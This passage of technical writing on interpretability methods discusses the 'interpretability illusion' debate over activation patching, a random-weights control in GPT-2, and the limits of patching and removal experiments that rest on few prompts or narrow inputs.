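In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network supports part of their objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden coordinates can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. The labels therefore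 depend on the choice of coordinates.

The evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. Because the method also succeeds on a random layer, its success alone doesn't show that a trained layer carries the information. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a researcher should patch the whole component, and also patch the direction with its disconnected part removed, before drawing that conclusion.

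An intervention's result also holds only for the inputs the researcher tested. Ma and Rui's patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair. At the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, the success rate of the line-break patch ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the 100 completions provide less information than 100 independent prompts would. The experiment also covers only couplets, and Gemma-3-27B may not use the line break the same way when it writes prose or code.

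The choice of inputs especially limits removal tests. If an activation has no component along v, removal leaves it unchanged. A direction that the model uses only in French could therefore appear irrelevant in a test on English prompts. Measuring how much the component along v varies across the test inputs shows whether there was anything to remove.
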